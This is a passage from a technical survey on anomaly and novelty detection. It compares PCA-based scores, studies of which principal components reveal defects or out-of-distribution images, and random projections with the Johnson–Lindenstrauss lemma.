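T² + Q/ρ, with ρ = (λₘ₊₁ + … + λ_d)/(d − m).

The corresponding density is a Gaussian on the kept coordinates multiplied by a Gaussian with the same variance ρ in every discarded direction. If the normal data form several clusters, a mixture of Gaussians can replace the first factor.

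Moghaddam and Pentland choose ρ to make the approximate density as close as possible to the true Gaussian in Kullback–Leibler divergence. That divergence is

J(ρ) = ½ × the sum, over the discarded directions, of [λᵢ/ρ − 1 + log(ρ/λᵢ)].

Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to ρ to zero gives the average of the discarded variances. With this ρ, the score also has the same mean over normal items as the true squared Mahalanobis distance. In a search for the left eye in about 7,000 photographs of faces, this density gave a better trade-off between detections and false alarms than the residual alone.

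The pooled score limits how far an item can lie from the mean in every direction, so it rejects both (50, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2). It can still miss a novelty, because it uses one variance for all the discarded directions. Suppose the running example has a fourth direction, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and we still keep only the first two. The discarded variances are 0.01 and 0.000001, which average about 0.005. The pooled score then misses the item (0, 0, 0, 0.05), because 0.05 is less than one standard deviation at the average variance, although it is 50 standard deviations in the fourth direction.

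| Score | Weight on a kept yᵢ² | Weight on a discarded yᵢ² | Score of the item | Threshold at 5 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T² | 1/λᵢ | 0 | 0 | 5.99 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0384 |
| Pooled | 1/λᵢ | 1/ρ | 0.50 | 10.8 |
| Full Mahalanobis, squared | 1/λᵢ | 1/λᵢ | 2,500 | 9.49 |

Only the full Mahalanobis distance flags the item. The item's pooled score of 0.50 is well below the average of 4 for normal items. Starting from the mean, an item must move about 232 standard deviations in the fourth direction before the pooled detector flags it. Pooling multiplies the contribution of each discarded direction by λᵢ/ρ, which is about 2 for the third direction and 1/5,000 for the fourth.

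Using the best ρ doesn't prevent this, because J is an average over normal items and doesn't depend on where anomalies fall. But a large J can serve as a warning. At the best ρ, J equals half the sum of log(ρ/λᵢ) over the discarded directions, which is zero only when all the discarded variances are equal. In this example J is 3.9, and nearly all of it comes from the fourth direction. If J is large, a designer could split the discarded directions into groups of similar variance and pool each group separately.

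Giving every direction its own variance can also cause false alarms over harmless rounding errors if an estimated variance is too small. Shrinkage avoids this by adding a constant to every variance, but that constant then determines the smallest deviation the detector flags. Adding 0.0001 in the example gives the fourth direction an effective standard deviation of about 0.01, so the same item is 5 standard deviations out instead of 50. The detector still flags it, but would accept a move of 0.02, which is 20 true standard deviations.

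### Major and minor components in intrusion detection

In an early experiment, published in 2003 as *A Novel Anomaly Detection Scheme Based on Principal Component Classifier*, Shyu, Chen and colleagues scored the smallest components separately. They tested PCA on KDD Cup 1999, a public collection of network connections labelled as normal or as attacks. They fitted the components to 34 numerical features of 5,000 normal connections, after removing the most extreme 0.5 percent. The test set had 92,279 normal connections and 39,674 attacks. They repeated the experiment with five training samples.

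Shyu and colleagues' detector computes two sums of yᵢ²/λᵢ. One covers the five major components, which together explain about half of the variance. The other covers the six or seven minor components with variances below 0.20, compared with an average of 1 across all components. The detector flags a connection if either sum exceeds its threshold. They expected the major components to reveal extreme values of individual features, and the minor ones to reveal connections that break the usual correlations between features.

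At a nominal false alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector caught 98.94 percent of the attacks, with an actual false alarm rate of 0.92 percent. A detector based on the single nearest neighbour caught 58.25 percent. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around an item with the density around its neighbours, caught 0.03 percent at the same setting but 98.70 percent when the false alarm rate was 4 percent. Such an abrupt jump suggests that many of the attacks were nearly identical and crossed the threshold together, so these percentages probably reflect far fewer than 39,674 independent tests.

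The minor components contributed little to the overall detection rate. In a preliminary run at the same false alarm rate, the major components alone caught 97.25 percent of attacks. Their contribution was clearer for probes, in which an attacker surveys a network for weaknesses. At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the major components caught 64 percent of the probes, the minor components 67 percent and the combination 83 percent. At 1 percent, the figures were 36, 40 and 41 percent. Only 414 of the attacks were probes, so missing all of them would lower the overall detection rate by about one percentage point.

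To save computing time, the detector also ignores the 22 or 23 components between the major and minor groups. A point can therefore lie any distance out along those components and still be accepted, as long as it is within the limits on the major and minor ones. The experiment did not test this gap.

### One component or several, and the residual in practice

Alkarem, Ammerman and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating lab-scaled offshore wind aerodynamic testing failure and developing solutions for early anomaly detections*, asked whether PCA could have given warning of an accident with a laboratory model of an offshore wind turbine. An operator had triggered the generator's emergency stop by mistake, and the rotor sped up until a blade struck the tower. The researchers reduced eight measurements of rotor speed, torque and loads on the tower either to the first component or to the several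 components that together explain 90 percent of the variance. A recurrent neural network then forecast the kept coordinates from their recent values, and the detector raised an alarm when the forecast error and its rate of change were both unusually large. They call this forecast error a reconstruction error, but it measures nothing in the discarded directions, so both versions detect novelty only in the kept coordinates.

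The one-component version detected more anomalous time steps than the version with several components. In the recording of the accident, it flagged 49 of the 51 anomalous steps and raised 4 false alarms, while the version with several components flagged 30 and raised none. Alkarem and colleagues also made three artificial anomalies by amplifying one of the bending moments at the base of the tower. In the mildest, the one-component version flagged 65 of 101 anomalous steps with 21 false alarms, and the other version flagged 18 with one false alarm. In the strongest, the one-component version flagged 89 and the other flagged 81. Neither version raised an alarm during a healthy run.

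This is weak evidence for keeping fewer components. The version with several components averages the errors across them, which dilutes an anomaly that appears mainly in the first. Alkarem and colleagues point out that detecting an anomaly in a measurement with little weight in the first component would probably require more components. They tested only one accident and alterations to one measurement, so the results depend heavily on how those anomalies aligned with the first component.

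In *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026), PCA reconstruction error rose clearly when an industrial plant shut down and restarted, but showed no distinct peaks for minor events such as temperature excursions and cuts in the production rate.

Liu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, tested PCA on operating records from 36 wind turbines. They kept 99 percent of the variance, used reconstruction error as the only score, and set the threshold on later normal data that they had not used for fitting. On 13 turbines held back for the final test, the detector caught 5 of 18 anomaly events and raised false alarms in 4 of 19 normal cases. At one of the three wind farms, it caught none of the five events.

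The threshold accounts for much of the low detection rate. When Liu and colleagues set it on the same data they had used to fit the components, the reconstruction error caught 13 events but raised false alarms in 12 normal cases. The choice of score may also have contributed. A much simpler score, the average of the three largest deviations in single measurements, caught 7 events with the same 4 false alarms, although the test was too small to show that it was better overall. A fault that moves several measurements together in their usual pattern leaves the reconstruction error almost unchanged, but deviations in single measurements can reveal it. Liu and colleagues did not score the kept coordinates, so it is unclear how many of the 13 missed events T² would have caught.

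## Experiments on which components reveal anomalies

Most experiments on which components reveal real anomalies use images. In most of these, a neural network turns each image into a list of features, and researchers vary only which components of the features they score or how much weight each one gets. Keeping the network fixed isolates the effect of that choice, although no choice of components can recover information the network failed to record.

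### Low-variance components in factory images

In 2020 Rippel and colleagues ran an influential experiment on MVTec AD, a public collection of photographs of factory products in 15 categories, such as screws, pills and carpet. Each category has defect-free images for fitting a detector, and images of both intact and defective items for testing it. Rippel and colleagues took features from nine levels of EfficientNet-B4, a network trained to classify everyday photographs. At level 7, the features for each image consist of 272 numbers.

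At that level, plain distance from the mean of the normal images had an AUROC of 82.9 percent. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before measuring distance raised this to 85.1 percent. The Mahalanobis distance, which also uses the correlations between features, reached 96.7 percent, so most of the improvement came from the correlations. As with the two pressure gauges, items that break a correlation stand out in the low-variance components.

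Rippel and colleagues therefore refitted the Gaussian to only the largest or only the smallest components. They call the second option negated PCA.

| Components kept | AUROC at level 7 | AUROC, scores summed over all levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 96.7 | 94.8 |
| Largest, holding 99 percent of the variance | 93.4 | 89.6 |
| Largest, holding 95 percent | 87.1 | 82.2 |
| Smallest, holding 1 percent | 96.1 | 95.6 |
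| Smallest, holding 0.1 percent | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Smallest, holding 0.01 percent | 89.6 | 94.0 |

The common rule of keeping the components that hold 99 percent of the variance would have discarded the more useful part of the features. At level 7, the last row covers about 16 of the 272 components. These hold 0.01 percent of the variance but detect defects better than the components that hold 95 percent of it.

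The table also limits the claim. The largest components alone still score 93.4 percent, so many defects show up there too. Keeping 95 percent of the variance instead of 99 lowers the score by another six points, so components of middling variance also matter. At the network's final level, the smallest components, with 0.01 percent of the variance, score 86.3 percent, which is lower than the 88.6 percent for the largest components, with 95 percent of the variance.

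### The cost in false alarms

Low-variance components are also the hardest to estimate. PCA picks the combinations of features that vary least in the sample, and some of these vary so little only by chance. Normal items outside the sample vary more along them, so the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the estimated variance, exaggerates how unusual those items are.

In the earlier example, the standard deviations were 10, 3 and 0.1. Suppose a small sample leads the designer to estimate the third as 0.05. Every deviation in that direction then counts double, and with the threshold at 2.80, the detector flags about 25 percent of normal items instead of the intended 5 percent.

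The problem was severe on MVTec AD, which has only about 240 normal training images per category on average. Rippel and colleagues took their thresholds from the chi-squared distribution. At a target of 0.3 percent false alarms, a detector using all the level-7 features of the smaller network, EfficientNet-B0, flagged 99.8 percent of the normal test images. Adding altered copies of the normal images to the training set helped. The next table shows the results for the same network with a target of 4.6 percent.

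| Components kept | AUROC | Actual false alarm rate | Anomalies detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest, holding 99 percent of the variance | 90.3 | 10.1 | 71.2 |
| All | 93.2 | 19.3 | 84.2 |
| Smallest, holding 1 percent | 93.7 | 29.8 | 88.9 |

With all the features of the larger EfficientNet-B4, the detector reached an AUROC of 97.1 percent but flagged 56 percent of normal images. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it does not reflect this false positive rate.

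Setting the threshold on held-out normal images, as in the fourth step of the pipeline, avoids the mismatch without removing the advantage of the small components. Rippel and colleagues also report results at stricter targets, where the actual false alarm rates of all three versions fall to between 5.8 and 6.8 percent. At those targets, the smallest components detect 74 percent of the anomalies, all components 73 percent and the largest 66 percent. So the drawback of low-variance components here was mostly a badly placed threshold. Holding out normal images can correct this, but with 240 images, it leaves fewer for estimating the variances.

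### Components that a classifier does not need

In the other study from 2020, *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi used a classification network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries. Those photographs were the normal data, and the anomalies were pictures of house numbers. The network's final features have 512 components.

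The first experiment tested which components the classes depend on. A simple classifier that used all 512 components was right 94.1 percent of the time. It did equally well with only the first nine. With the other 503, it was right 20.5 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

The roles nearly reversed for detection. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean gave an AUROC of 93.9 percent with all components, 88.1 percent with only the first nine, and 94.1 percent with only the other 503. A version that ignored the classes and measured distance from the overall mean scored 93.9 percent with or without the first nine.

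A reduction's effect on another task can be a poor guide to its effect on novelty detection. Keeping only the first nine components would not have hurt the classifier, but it would have lowered the detector's AUROC by almost six points. However, this evidence comes from only one network and one kind of anomaly, which was very conspicuous. Components 10 to 512 also cover a wide range of variances, so the result does not show that the lowest-variance components revealed the anomalies.

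### Choosing components without knowing the anomalies

If low variance were a reliable sign of usefulness, a designer could pick components from normal data alone. Gula and Bertoldo (2023), in *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection*, tested this on MVTec AD with features from EfficientNet-B0. They ignored variance and searched directly for the components that detect best:

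1. Rescale every component so that normal images have a standard deviation of 1 along it. The Mahalanobis distance is then ordinary length, and leaving out a component just means leaving out one coordinate.
2. Start with no components and add the one that gives the highest AUROC on a set of normal and defective images.
3. Add whichever component raises the AUROC most in combination with those already chosen, and repeat.

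In a first experiment, they deliberately chose and evaluated components on the same test images to find out how good a selection could be. Between 30 and 40 components were enough for high scores, and in several categories fewer than ten separated defective from intact items perfectly. Ordinary and negated PCA generally did worse, even with their best number of components. The search tended to pick the components with the largest variance first for bottles and tiles, but in the other categories the order looked random with respect to variance.

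This contradicts the strong form of the low-variance hypothesis, that a component's variance predicts its usefulness. It is consistent with the measurements of Rippel and colleagues, who compared large groups of components, because the low-variance components can jointly contain enough information even if the ten best components are scattered across the whole range. Many components also turned out to be redundant, and the order in which nearly equal components are selected is partly luck. Searching through hundreds of components on one small test set increases the role of luck. The toothbrush category, for example, has only 30 defective images.

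Gula and Bertoldo's other experiments are more relevant to novelty detection because they used different defects to choose the components and to test them. In one, the search used a single type of defect and the test used all the other types in the category. In most categories the chosen components performed well below the level the first experiment had shown to be possible, although they often still beat both kinds of PCA. In another, the search used a few images of every type of defect. The results were slightly better and more consistent, but the search still selected components that made detection worse.

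Poor transfer is serious when nobody knows the anomalies in advance. Suppose scratches shift one component by five standard deviations and missing parts shift another by five. A designer who has examples only of scratches keeps the first component and, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, catches 99.9 percent of scratches but only 5 percent of missing parts, which is no better than chance. Keeping both components would catch 99.6 percent of each, so adding the second barely reduces the detection of scratches. Keeping hundreds would reduce it more, because every irrelevant component adds random variation to the score, as Reiss and colleagues showed. The designer has to weigh a known loss of detection on the expected anomalies against an unknown loss on the rest.

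Jiang, Bertoldo and Decencière (2023), in *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection*, looked for a rule for choosing how many of the smallest components to keep. The best number differed between categories and between levels of the network. Cutting where neighbouring eigenvalues differ most worked for tiles and zippers but kept too many components for carpet and grid. A rule based on how closely each component follows a Gaussian distribution lost much of the useful information, and four other rules performed very badly. The most promising approach was to add artificial defects to normal images and find the number of components that separated them best, but this again requires guessing what the anomalies look like.

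### Giving the residual directions their due weight

More recent work keeps the low-variance directions but changes how the detector scores them. The plain reconstruction error Q adds up squared deviations without regard to how much each direction normally varies. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, replace it with a Mahalanobis distance on the residual. A small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, learns to reproduce the features of normal medical images. If r is the difference between an image's features and their reconstruction, and Σᵣ is the covariance of r over normal images, the score is

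rᵀ Σᵣ⁻¹ r.

Di Salvo and colleagues tested the score in five comparisons on microscope images of cells, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Its average AUROC was 86.0 percent, against 81.6 percent for the plain error of the same autoencoder. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the miss rate fell from 50.7 to 42.7 percent. The best rival, a Mahalanobis distance on rescaled features that also uses class labels, had an AUROC of 85.3 percent, and an unweighted PCA residual reached 85.0 percent. The weighting therefore improved the autoencoder's AUROC by 4.4 points, but the whole method was only one point better than PCA.

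They also measured where the anomalies deviated by dividing, for each residual direction, the mean squared deviation of the anomalies by that of the normal images. This ratio was 1.64 times larger on average in the low-variance directions than in the high-variance ones. That supports a mild form of the low-variance hypothesis, since a factor of 1.64 is far from a complete separation. The measurement also comes from a single pair of datasets with very different cell images, and even the plain error had an average AUROC of 99.9 percent on anomalies of that kind, so we can't infer from it where the harder anomalies lay.

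Plain residuals can work well when the features are good. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) fits PCA to features of small image patches from DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision network. It keeps 99 percent of the variance, scores each patch by its reconstruction error and averages the highest 1 percent of patch scores. With one normal image per category, plus rotated copies, its AUROC was 97.1 percent on MVTec AD and 93.2 percent on VisA, another collection of factory images. AnomalyDINO, a nearest-neighbour method that also uses DINOv2 features, scored 96.6 and 87.4 percent. The lead on MVTec AD is smaller than the variation between runs with different normal images. The lead on VisA is substantial, but it shrinks to about two points with four normal images.

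Varying the share of variance kept from 95 to 99 percent changed the AUROC on MVTec AD with one normal image by only 0.1 points, but keeping 100 percent lowered it to 45.6 percent. With all the variance kept there is no residual to score, so the detector would have failed wherever the anomalies were. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that anomalies lie mainly in the residual, though Lendering and colleagues take it as confirmation. A fair test would also have scored the kept coordinates, for example with T².

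Nearest-neighbour scores have a related weakness even when no direction has been discarded. Suppose the score is the distance to the tenth neighbour, computed on 1,000 normal examples from the earlier case with standard deviations of 10, 3 and 0.1. The item (0, 0, 2) is about 2.1 units from its tenth neighbour. Normal items at the sparse edge of the data are farther than that from theirs, so a false alarm rate of 5 percent needs a threshold of about 3. The detector therefore accepts the item, although it lies 20 standard deviations out, because ordinary distances in the two wide directions outweigh the deviation in the narrow one.

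Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, found this pattern in the features of image classifiers. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the leading directions held 28 times as much variance as all the others together. To correct for it, they measure the nearest-neighbour distance separately in the leading and the remaining directions, express each distance in standard deviations from its average over normal images, and take the mean of the two.

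With a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average AUROC over seven sets of anomalies rose from 91.5 to 93.7 percent. The largest gain was on handwritten digits, where the share of anomalies missed at a 5 percent false alarm rate fell from 31.3 to 2.3 percent. With another network trained on CIFAR-100, however, handwritten digits became slightly harder to detect. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the average AUROC rose from 83.9 to 85.2 percent, but on one set of deliberately difficult images it fell from 84.0 to 79.1 percent. Peng and colleagues also highlight an improvement from 79.7 to 94.9 percent on images with added noise, but the 79.7 percent comes from a score based on the classifier's confidence. The ordinary nearest-neighbour score already reached 93.4 percent.

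### Directions that barely affect the output

A direction can be unimportant to a network without having low variance. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) sort directions by their effect on a classifier's class scores instead of by variance. The classifier's last layer multiplies the features a by a weight matrix W to get a score for each class. A singular value decomposition of W gives a set of perpendicular directions in feature space, each with a singular value σ. Moving the features one unit along a direction changes the class scores by a vector of length σ. The small-effect part of the features lies in the null space, where σ = 0, and the directions with small σ. The remaining directions contain the large-effect part. Zöngür and colleagues choose the division so that the two parts have about the same average length for normal images.

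A network trained on ImageNet was tested with near anomalies, which resemble the ImageNet classes, and far anomalies, which differ more. The rows of the table differ only in the directions used. The score is always the similarity between an image's features and those of the most similar normal images.

| Directions scored | AUROC, near anomalies | AUROC, far anomalies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large effect on the output | 70.2 | 76.3 |
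| All | 71.8 | 87.8 |
| Small effect on the output | 67.5 | 92.7 |
| PCA residual, holding 5 percent of the variance | 64.1 | 71.6 |

The small-effect directions worked best for far anomalies but worse than the large-effect directions for near anomalies. A designer who tested only far anomalies would conclude that the large-effect directions could be dropped, and would then miss some near anomalies. Zöngür and colleagues combine both sets of directions in a detector that reaches 84.2 percent on near anomalies and 97.0 percent on far ones, compared with 81.4 and 96.5 percent for the best earlier method in their tests.

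The PCA residual did much worse on far anomalies, and most of the gap comes from a single direction. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so features can vary along one direction without affecting the classifier's decision. In this network, that direction lies close to several high-variance components, especially the largest. When Zöngür and colleagues moved this direction into the PCA residual, the AUROC on far anomalies rose from 71.6 to 90.6 percent. One of the most informative directions for detecting these anomalies therefore had high variance.

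The result also depends on the network. Across four sets of anomalies, the small-effect directions alone averaged 89.9 percent with the main network, ResNet-50, but 76.2 percent with the smaller MobileNetV2. With MobileNetV2, they scored 96.4 percent on images of textures and 64.8 percent on photographs of places.

### Where the results conflict

The sharpest disagreement is over whether dropping low-variance directions helps or harms. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on four photo datasets with six sets of anomalies. They also tested projecting the features onto the leading principal components before scoring. They report AUGRC, an error measure on which lower is better. AUGRC points are not comparable with AUROC points.

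On convolutional networks trained from scratch, the projection improved the Mahalanobis distance by 24.1 points on average, with gains in 50 comparisons and losses in 14. Rippel and colleagues had found that the same kind of step lowered the AUROC from 96.7 to 93.4 percent. But on vision transformers pretrained on other images, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that residual and reconstruction scores, which use only the low-variance directions, were among the best at every degree of difference between normal and anomalous images.

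Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link the difference to how tightly the features of each class cluster around their class mean. The features clustered tightly in the convolutional networks, where the minor components seem to contain mainly nuisance variation. They clustered loosely in the transformers, where the minor components retain traces of pretraining. This would also explain the result on the factory images, since Rippel and colleagues used a network pretrained on everyday photographs. The link is a correlation, as they acknowledge, and two other studies fit it badly. Kamoi and Kobayashi used a convolutional network trained directly on the normal classes, and leaving out the minor components hurt detection. Peng and colleagues argue that tighter clustering makes the residual cleaner and so more informative. Their own comparison supports this only weakly, because separate scoring reduced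 misses by about six percentage points both in a network with tight clustering and in one without.

The results may conflict partly because the studies divide the components at different points. Kamoi and Kobayashi's nine leading components explain about 70 percent of the variance, so their "minor" group includes many components that a projection keeping most of the variance would retain. If components of intermediate variance are informative and the smallest are mostly estimation error, dropping everything after the ninth would harm a detector, while dropping only the smallest would help it. The factory results are compatible with this, because the components with the last 0.01 percent of the variance did worse at level 7 than those with the last 1 percent. None of the studies tested the middle range by itself.

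Results also conflict for the full Mahalanobis distance, which gives the smallest components the most weight. It did very well on factory images, but Zöngür and colleagues report an average AUROC of 55.5 percent for it on ImageNet, compared with 85.0 percent for a nearest-neighbour score. On two sets of scene photographs, it did worse than guessing. The length of the feature vectors explains at least some of this. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier first rescaled all vectors to the same length, the Mahalanobis distance was the best of all their scores in 34 percent of the ImageNet comparisons, against 6 percent without rescaling. A poor result for a score is therefore not always evidence about the components it weights most heavily.

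None of the anomalies behind these figures were chosen to defeat the detector. The makers of MVTec AD damaged products by hand to imitate factory defects, and most of the other studies took photographs from unrelated collections. Kamoi and Kobayashi did include images altered to fool the classifier, though not the detector, and these too varied unusually widely along the minor components. They cite Carlini and Wagner, who found that an attacker could evade several detectors of altered images fairly easily. A detector can have a high AUROC and still be vulnerable to such an attack. The residual score of Lendering and colleagues detects factory defects with an AUROC of 97 percent, but like any residual score it misses anomalies that stay inside the kept subspace.

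## Random projections and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss guarantee

PCA chooses its kept directions from the normal data, and the experiments disagree about which components a detector ought to keep. A random projection avoids the choice by picking directions at random, without looking at the data. The usual form maps an item x with d measurements to

T(x) = Gx/√m,

where G is a table of m rows and d columns filled with independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Each of the m new numbers is therefore a random weighted sum of all the measurements.

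PCA minimises the total squared error over the normal data. Achlioptas points out in *Database-friendly Random Projections* that it may bring two particular items arbitrarily close together if that lowers the total. By contrast, a random projection approximately preserves the distance between every pair of items if m is large enough. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved this in 1984, and their lemma is the main theoretical argument for using random projections in novelty detection.

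### The lemma and its proof

Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, prove the following version. Take any ε between 0 and 1 and any set of n points in d dimensions. If

m ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3),

then there is a map f to m dimensions such that every two points u and v in the set satisfy

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖².

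ε bounds the relative change in squared distance, so when ε is 10 percent, the distance itself changes by at most slightly more than 5 percent. The required number of dimensions, m, grows with the logarithm of the number of points, n, and doesn't depend on the original number of dimensions, d.

Dasgupta and Gupta project onto a random subspace. The argument is slightly shorter for the Gaussian table G:

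1. Fix two points and let x = u − v. Each entry of Gx is a sum of independent normal variables with total variance ‖x‖². The ratio ‖T(x)‖²/‖x‖² therefore behaves like the average of m squared standard normal values, which has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/m).
2. Such an average rarely strays far from its mean. A standard tail bound puts the chance that the ratio exceeds 1 + ε at no more than exp(−(m/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3)). The same bound covers the chance that the ratio falls below 1 − ε.
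3. With m as large as the lemma requires, this bound is at most 1/n². The map therefore distorts the chosen pair by more than ε with probability at most 2/n².
4. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound), which is n(n − 1)/2 × 2/n² = 1 − 1/n. A random map therefore preserves all the pairs with probability at least 1/n, so a suitable map must exist.

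A success chance of 1/n is enough for an existence proof, and a designer could keep drawing maps until one passed a check of every pair. For a designer who wants to draw only once, Achlioptas replaces the 4 in the formula with 4 + 2β, which lowers the chance of any failure to n^(−β). The bound still holds if each entry of G is +1 or −1 with equal probability instead of a normal draw. It also holds for a suitably scaled table in which about two thirds of the entries are zero, which cuts the computation to a third.

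### The dimensions it takes

The table applies both formulas to 10,000 points. The last column uses β = 1, so that the chance of any failure is at most 1 in 10,000.

| Largest change in squared distance | Dimensions, Dasgupta and Gupta | Dimensions, one reliable draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 7,895 | 11,842 |
| 20 percent | 2,126 | 3,189 |
| 50 percent | 443 | 664 |

For data with 1,000 measurements, only the last row reduces the number of dimensions. *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features* (2021), a tutorial, reports a proof by Larsen and Nelson that no map, linear or nonlinear, can improve on the bound in general by more than a constant factor.

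A detector compares one new item with the normal examples, so it doesn't need the distances between every pair to be preserved. This reduces the required number of dimensions less than one might expect. For 10,000 examples and a 1 percent chance of failure, the tail bound in step 2 still requires 6,218 dimensions at 10 percent distortion and 349 at 50 percent. The number of pairs enters the bound only through a logarithm, so the number of dimensions depends mostly on the distortion ε.

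A reduction of this size is useful for neighbour search because the time needed to compare two examples is proportional to the number of measurements. Going from 100,000 measurements to 2,126 makes each comparison about 47 times faster. The projection also mostly preserves the order of the neighbours. If one example is at least 23 percent farther away than another, a 20 percent distortion of squared distances cannot reverse their order.

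A kernel density estimate is unworkable in 443 dimensions. By the sample-size formula given earlier, it would need about 10¹⁷⁹ examples to match the accuracy of 100 examples in one dimension. A designer could ignore the lemma and project to five dimensions, where about 4,000 examples are enough, but so few dimensions preserve distances badly. The squared distance between two given items falls between 0.23 and 2.2 times its true value in only 90 percent of projections. The lemma therefore gives useful guarantees only when there are too many dimensions for density estimation.

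Random projection doesn't remove the near-equality of distances in high dimensions either. Kirner, Schubert and Zimek (2017) note in *Good and Bad Neighborhood Approximations for Outlier Detection Ensembles* that a map that preserves distances also preserves their tendency to be nearly equal. If an item's nearest and farthest examples are only 5 percent apart in the original space, a map that changes distances by 5 percent can reverse their order.

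The guarantees improve when the data have a simple structure. Kaban (2016), in *A New Look at Nearest Neighbours*, uses an extension of the lemma to infinite sets that replaces ln n with γ², a measure of the set's complexity. This measure is small if the items lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface, or if only a few of their measurements are non-zero. Kaban proves that the number of examples a nearest-neighbour classifier needs is then exponential in γ instead of d. In bounded spaces the same improvement holds without projection, so it comes from the structure of the data, and the projection only reduces the computation. The theorem concerns classification with labelled examples. Novelty detection poses a further difficulty, because γ describes the set of all possible inputs, and an anomaly may fall outside the set that the normal data suggest.

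### Using the projection only to find neighbours

The local outlier factor requires the neighbours of every item. For 300,000 items, comparing all pairs means computing about 45 billion distances. de Vries, Chawla and Houle (2012), in *Density-preserving projections for large-scale local anomaly detection*, introduced a faster method, projection-indexed nearest neighbours (PINN). Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, and Kirner and colleagues describe how it works:

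1. Project all the items to a few dimensions at random.
2. Build a search index on the projected items, such as a tree that groups nearby points together.
3. For each item, fetch more neighbours from the index than the score requires.
4. Compute the distances to these candidates from all the original measurements, and keep the nearest ones.
5. Calculate the local outlier factor from the neighbours that remain.

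If the index supplies 50 candidates for each of the 300,000 items, the fourth step computes 15 million full distances instead of 45 billion.

De Vries and colleagues tested PINN on real datasets with up to 300,000 items and 102,600 dimensions. They report that on many of these datasets it measured the local outlier factor better than a random projection or PCA alone. They also prove that a random projection preserves the density of the data along the lower-dimensional surface on which they lie.

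PINN avoids the central problem of reduced data because it uses the projection only to shortlist candidates. Two items with the same reduced description get the same candidates, but their scores can differ because they depend on all the original measurements. If an anomaly lies far from the normal data along a discarded direction, its shortlist consists of normal items that are close to it in the projection, but the distances computed in step 4 are all large.

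The remaining errors also tend to be less harmful for a gate. If the shortlist omits a true neighbour, the distance to the k-th nearest candidate can be too large but never too small. A detector that compares this distance with a fixed threshold may therefore raise extra false alarms, but it will not miss an anomaly because of the omission. The local outlier factor can miss one, because it is a ratio, and overestimated distances among the neighbours can make an isolated item look ordinary.

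The shortlist has to be generous because search indexes are fast only in very few dimensions. Kirner and colleagues found that an index on two-dimensional data found neighbours more than 200 times as fast as comparing every pair. On 27-dimensional data, the best index saved only a quarter of the time, and another took twice as long. The lemma requires 443 dimensions for even a 50 percent distortion, and an index on that many would probably save no time. PINN therefore has to project to fewer dimensions than the guarantee requires, and the extra candidates make up for neighbours that the projection misplaces.

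Some detectors skip the refinement and use whatever neighbours an approximate search returns. *On the Design of Scalable Outlier Detection Methods* (2024) reports that neighbour distances and local outlier factors remain robust even when the approximate neighbours are far from the exact ones, although its approximations come from neighbour graphs, not random projections. Kirner and colleagues found that searching along a space-filling curve, a single line that winds through the whole space, tends to overstate distances most for isolated items, which makes anomalies easier to spot. Search methods based on random projections lack this bias and brought no large benefit.

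Random projection can harm detectors that examine measurements one at a time. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *SUOD*, a system for running many detectors quickly, offer random projection but warn against relying on it for Isolation Forest, which separates items by splitting the range of one measurement after another, and HBOS, which builds a histogram for each measurement. Suppose an item lies 10 standard deviations out in one of 1,000 independent measurements of equal variance. A histogram of that measurement makes the item obvious. After a random projection, each new number mixes all 1,000 measurements, and the outlying value typically shifts the item by only about 0.3 standard deviations in each.

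### PCA residuals after a random projection

Ding and Kolaczyk (2011), in *A Compressed PCA Subspace Method for Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, analysed a detector that applies a random projection and then PCA. The projection reduces d measurements to m, and PCA removes the leading components of the projected data. The detector's score, Q*, is the squared length of the remainder. They compared Q* with Q, the ordinary reconstruction error on the original data. They projected the data first because PCA on very many measurements is slow, and because an internet provider may prefer to share projected traffic records instead of the originals.

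The theorems assume that normal data is Gaussian, with large variances in a few directions and variance 1 in all the others. They apply as d and m grow in proportion, provided that the designer removes more components than there are large variances and that every large variance exceeds 1 + √c, where c = d/m is the compression ratio. Over normal items, the mean of Q* then differs from the mean of Q only by a bounded amount, but the variance of Q* is about c + 1 times that of Q.

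The factor arises because the projection keeps the residual directions' total variance at about d but divides it among fewer numbers. Before the projection, the total is a sum of about d small independent terms whose fluctuations largely cancel, and Q has a variance of about 2d. Afterwards, the total comes from only m numbers with a variance of c each, which contribute 2mc² = 2dc to the variance of the score. The random map also leaves slight correlations between those numbers, which contribute another 2d.

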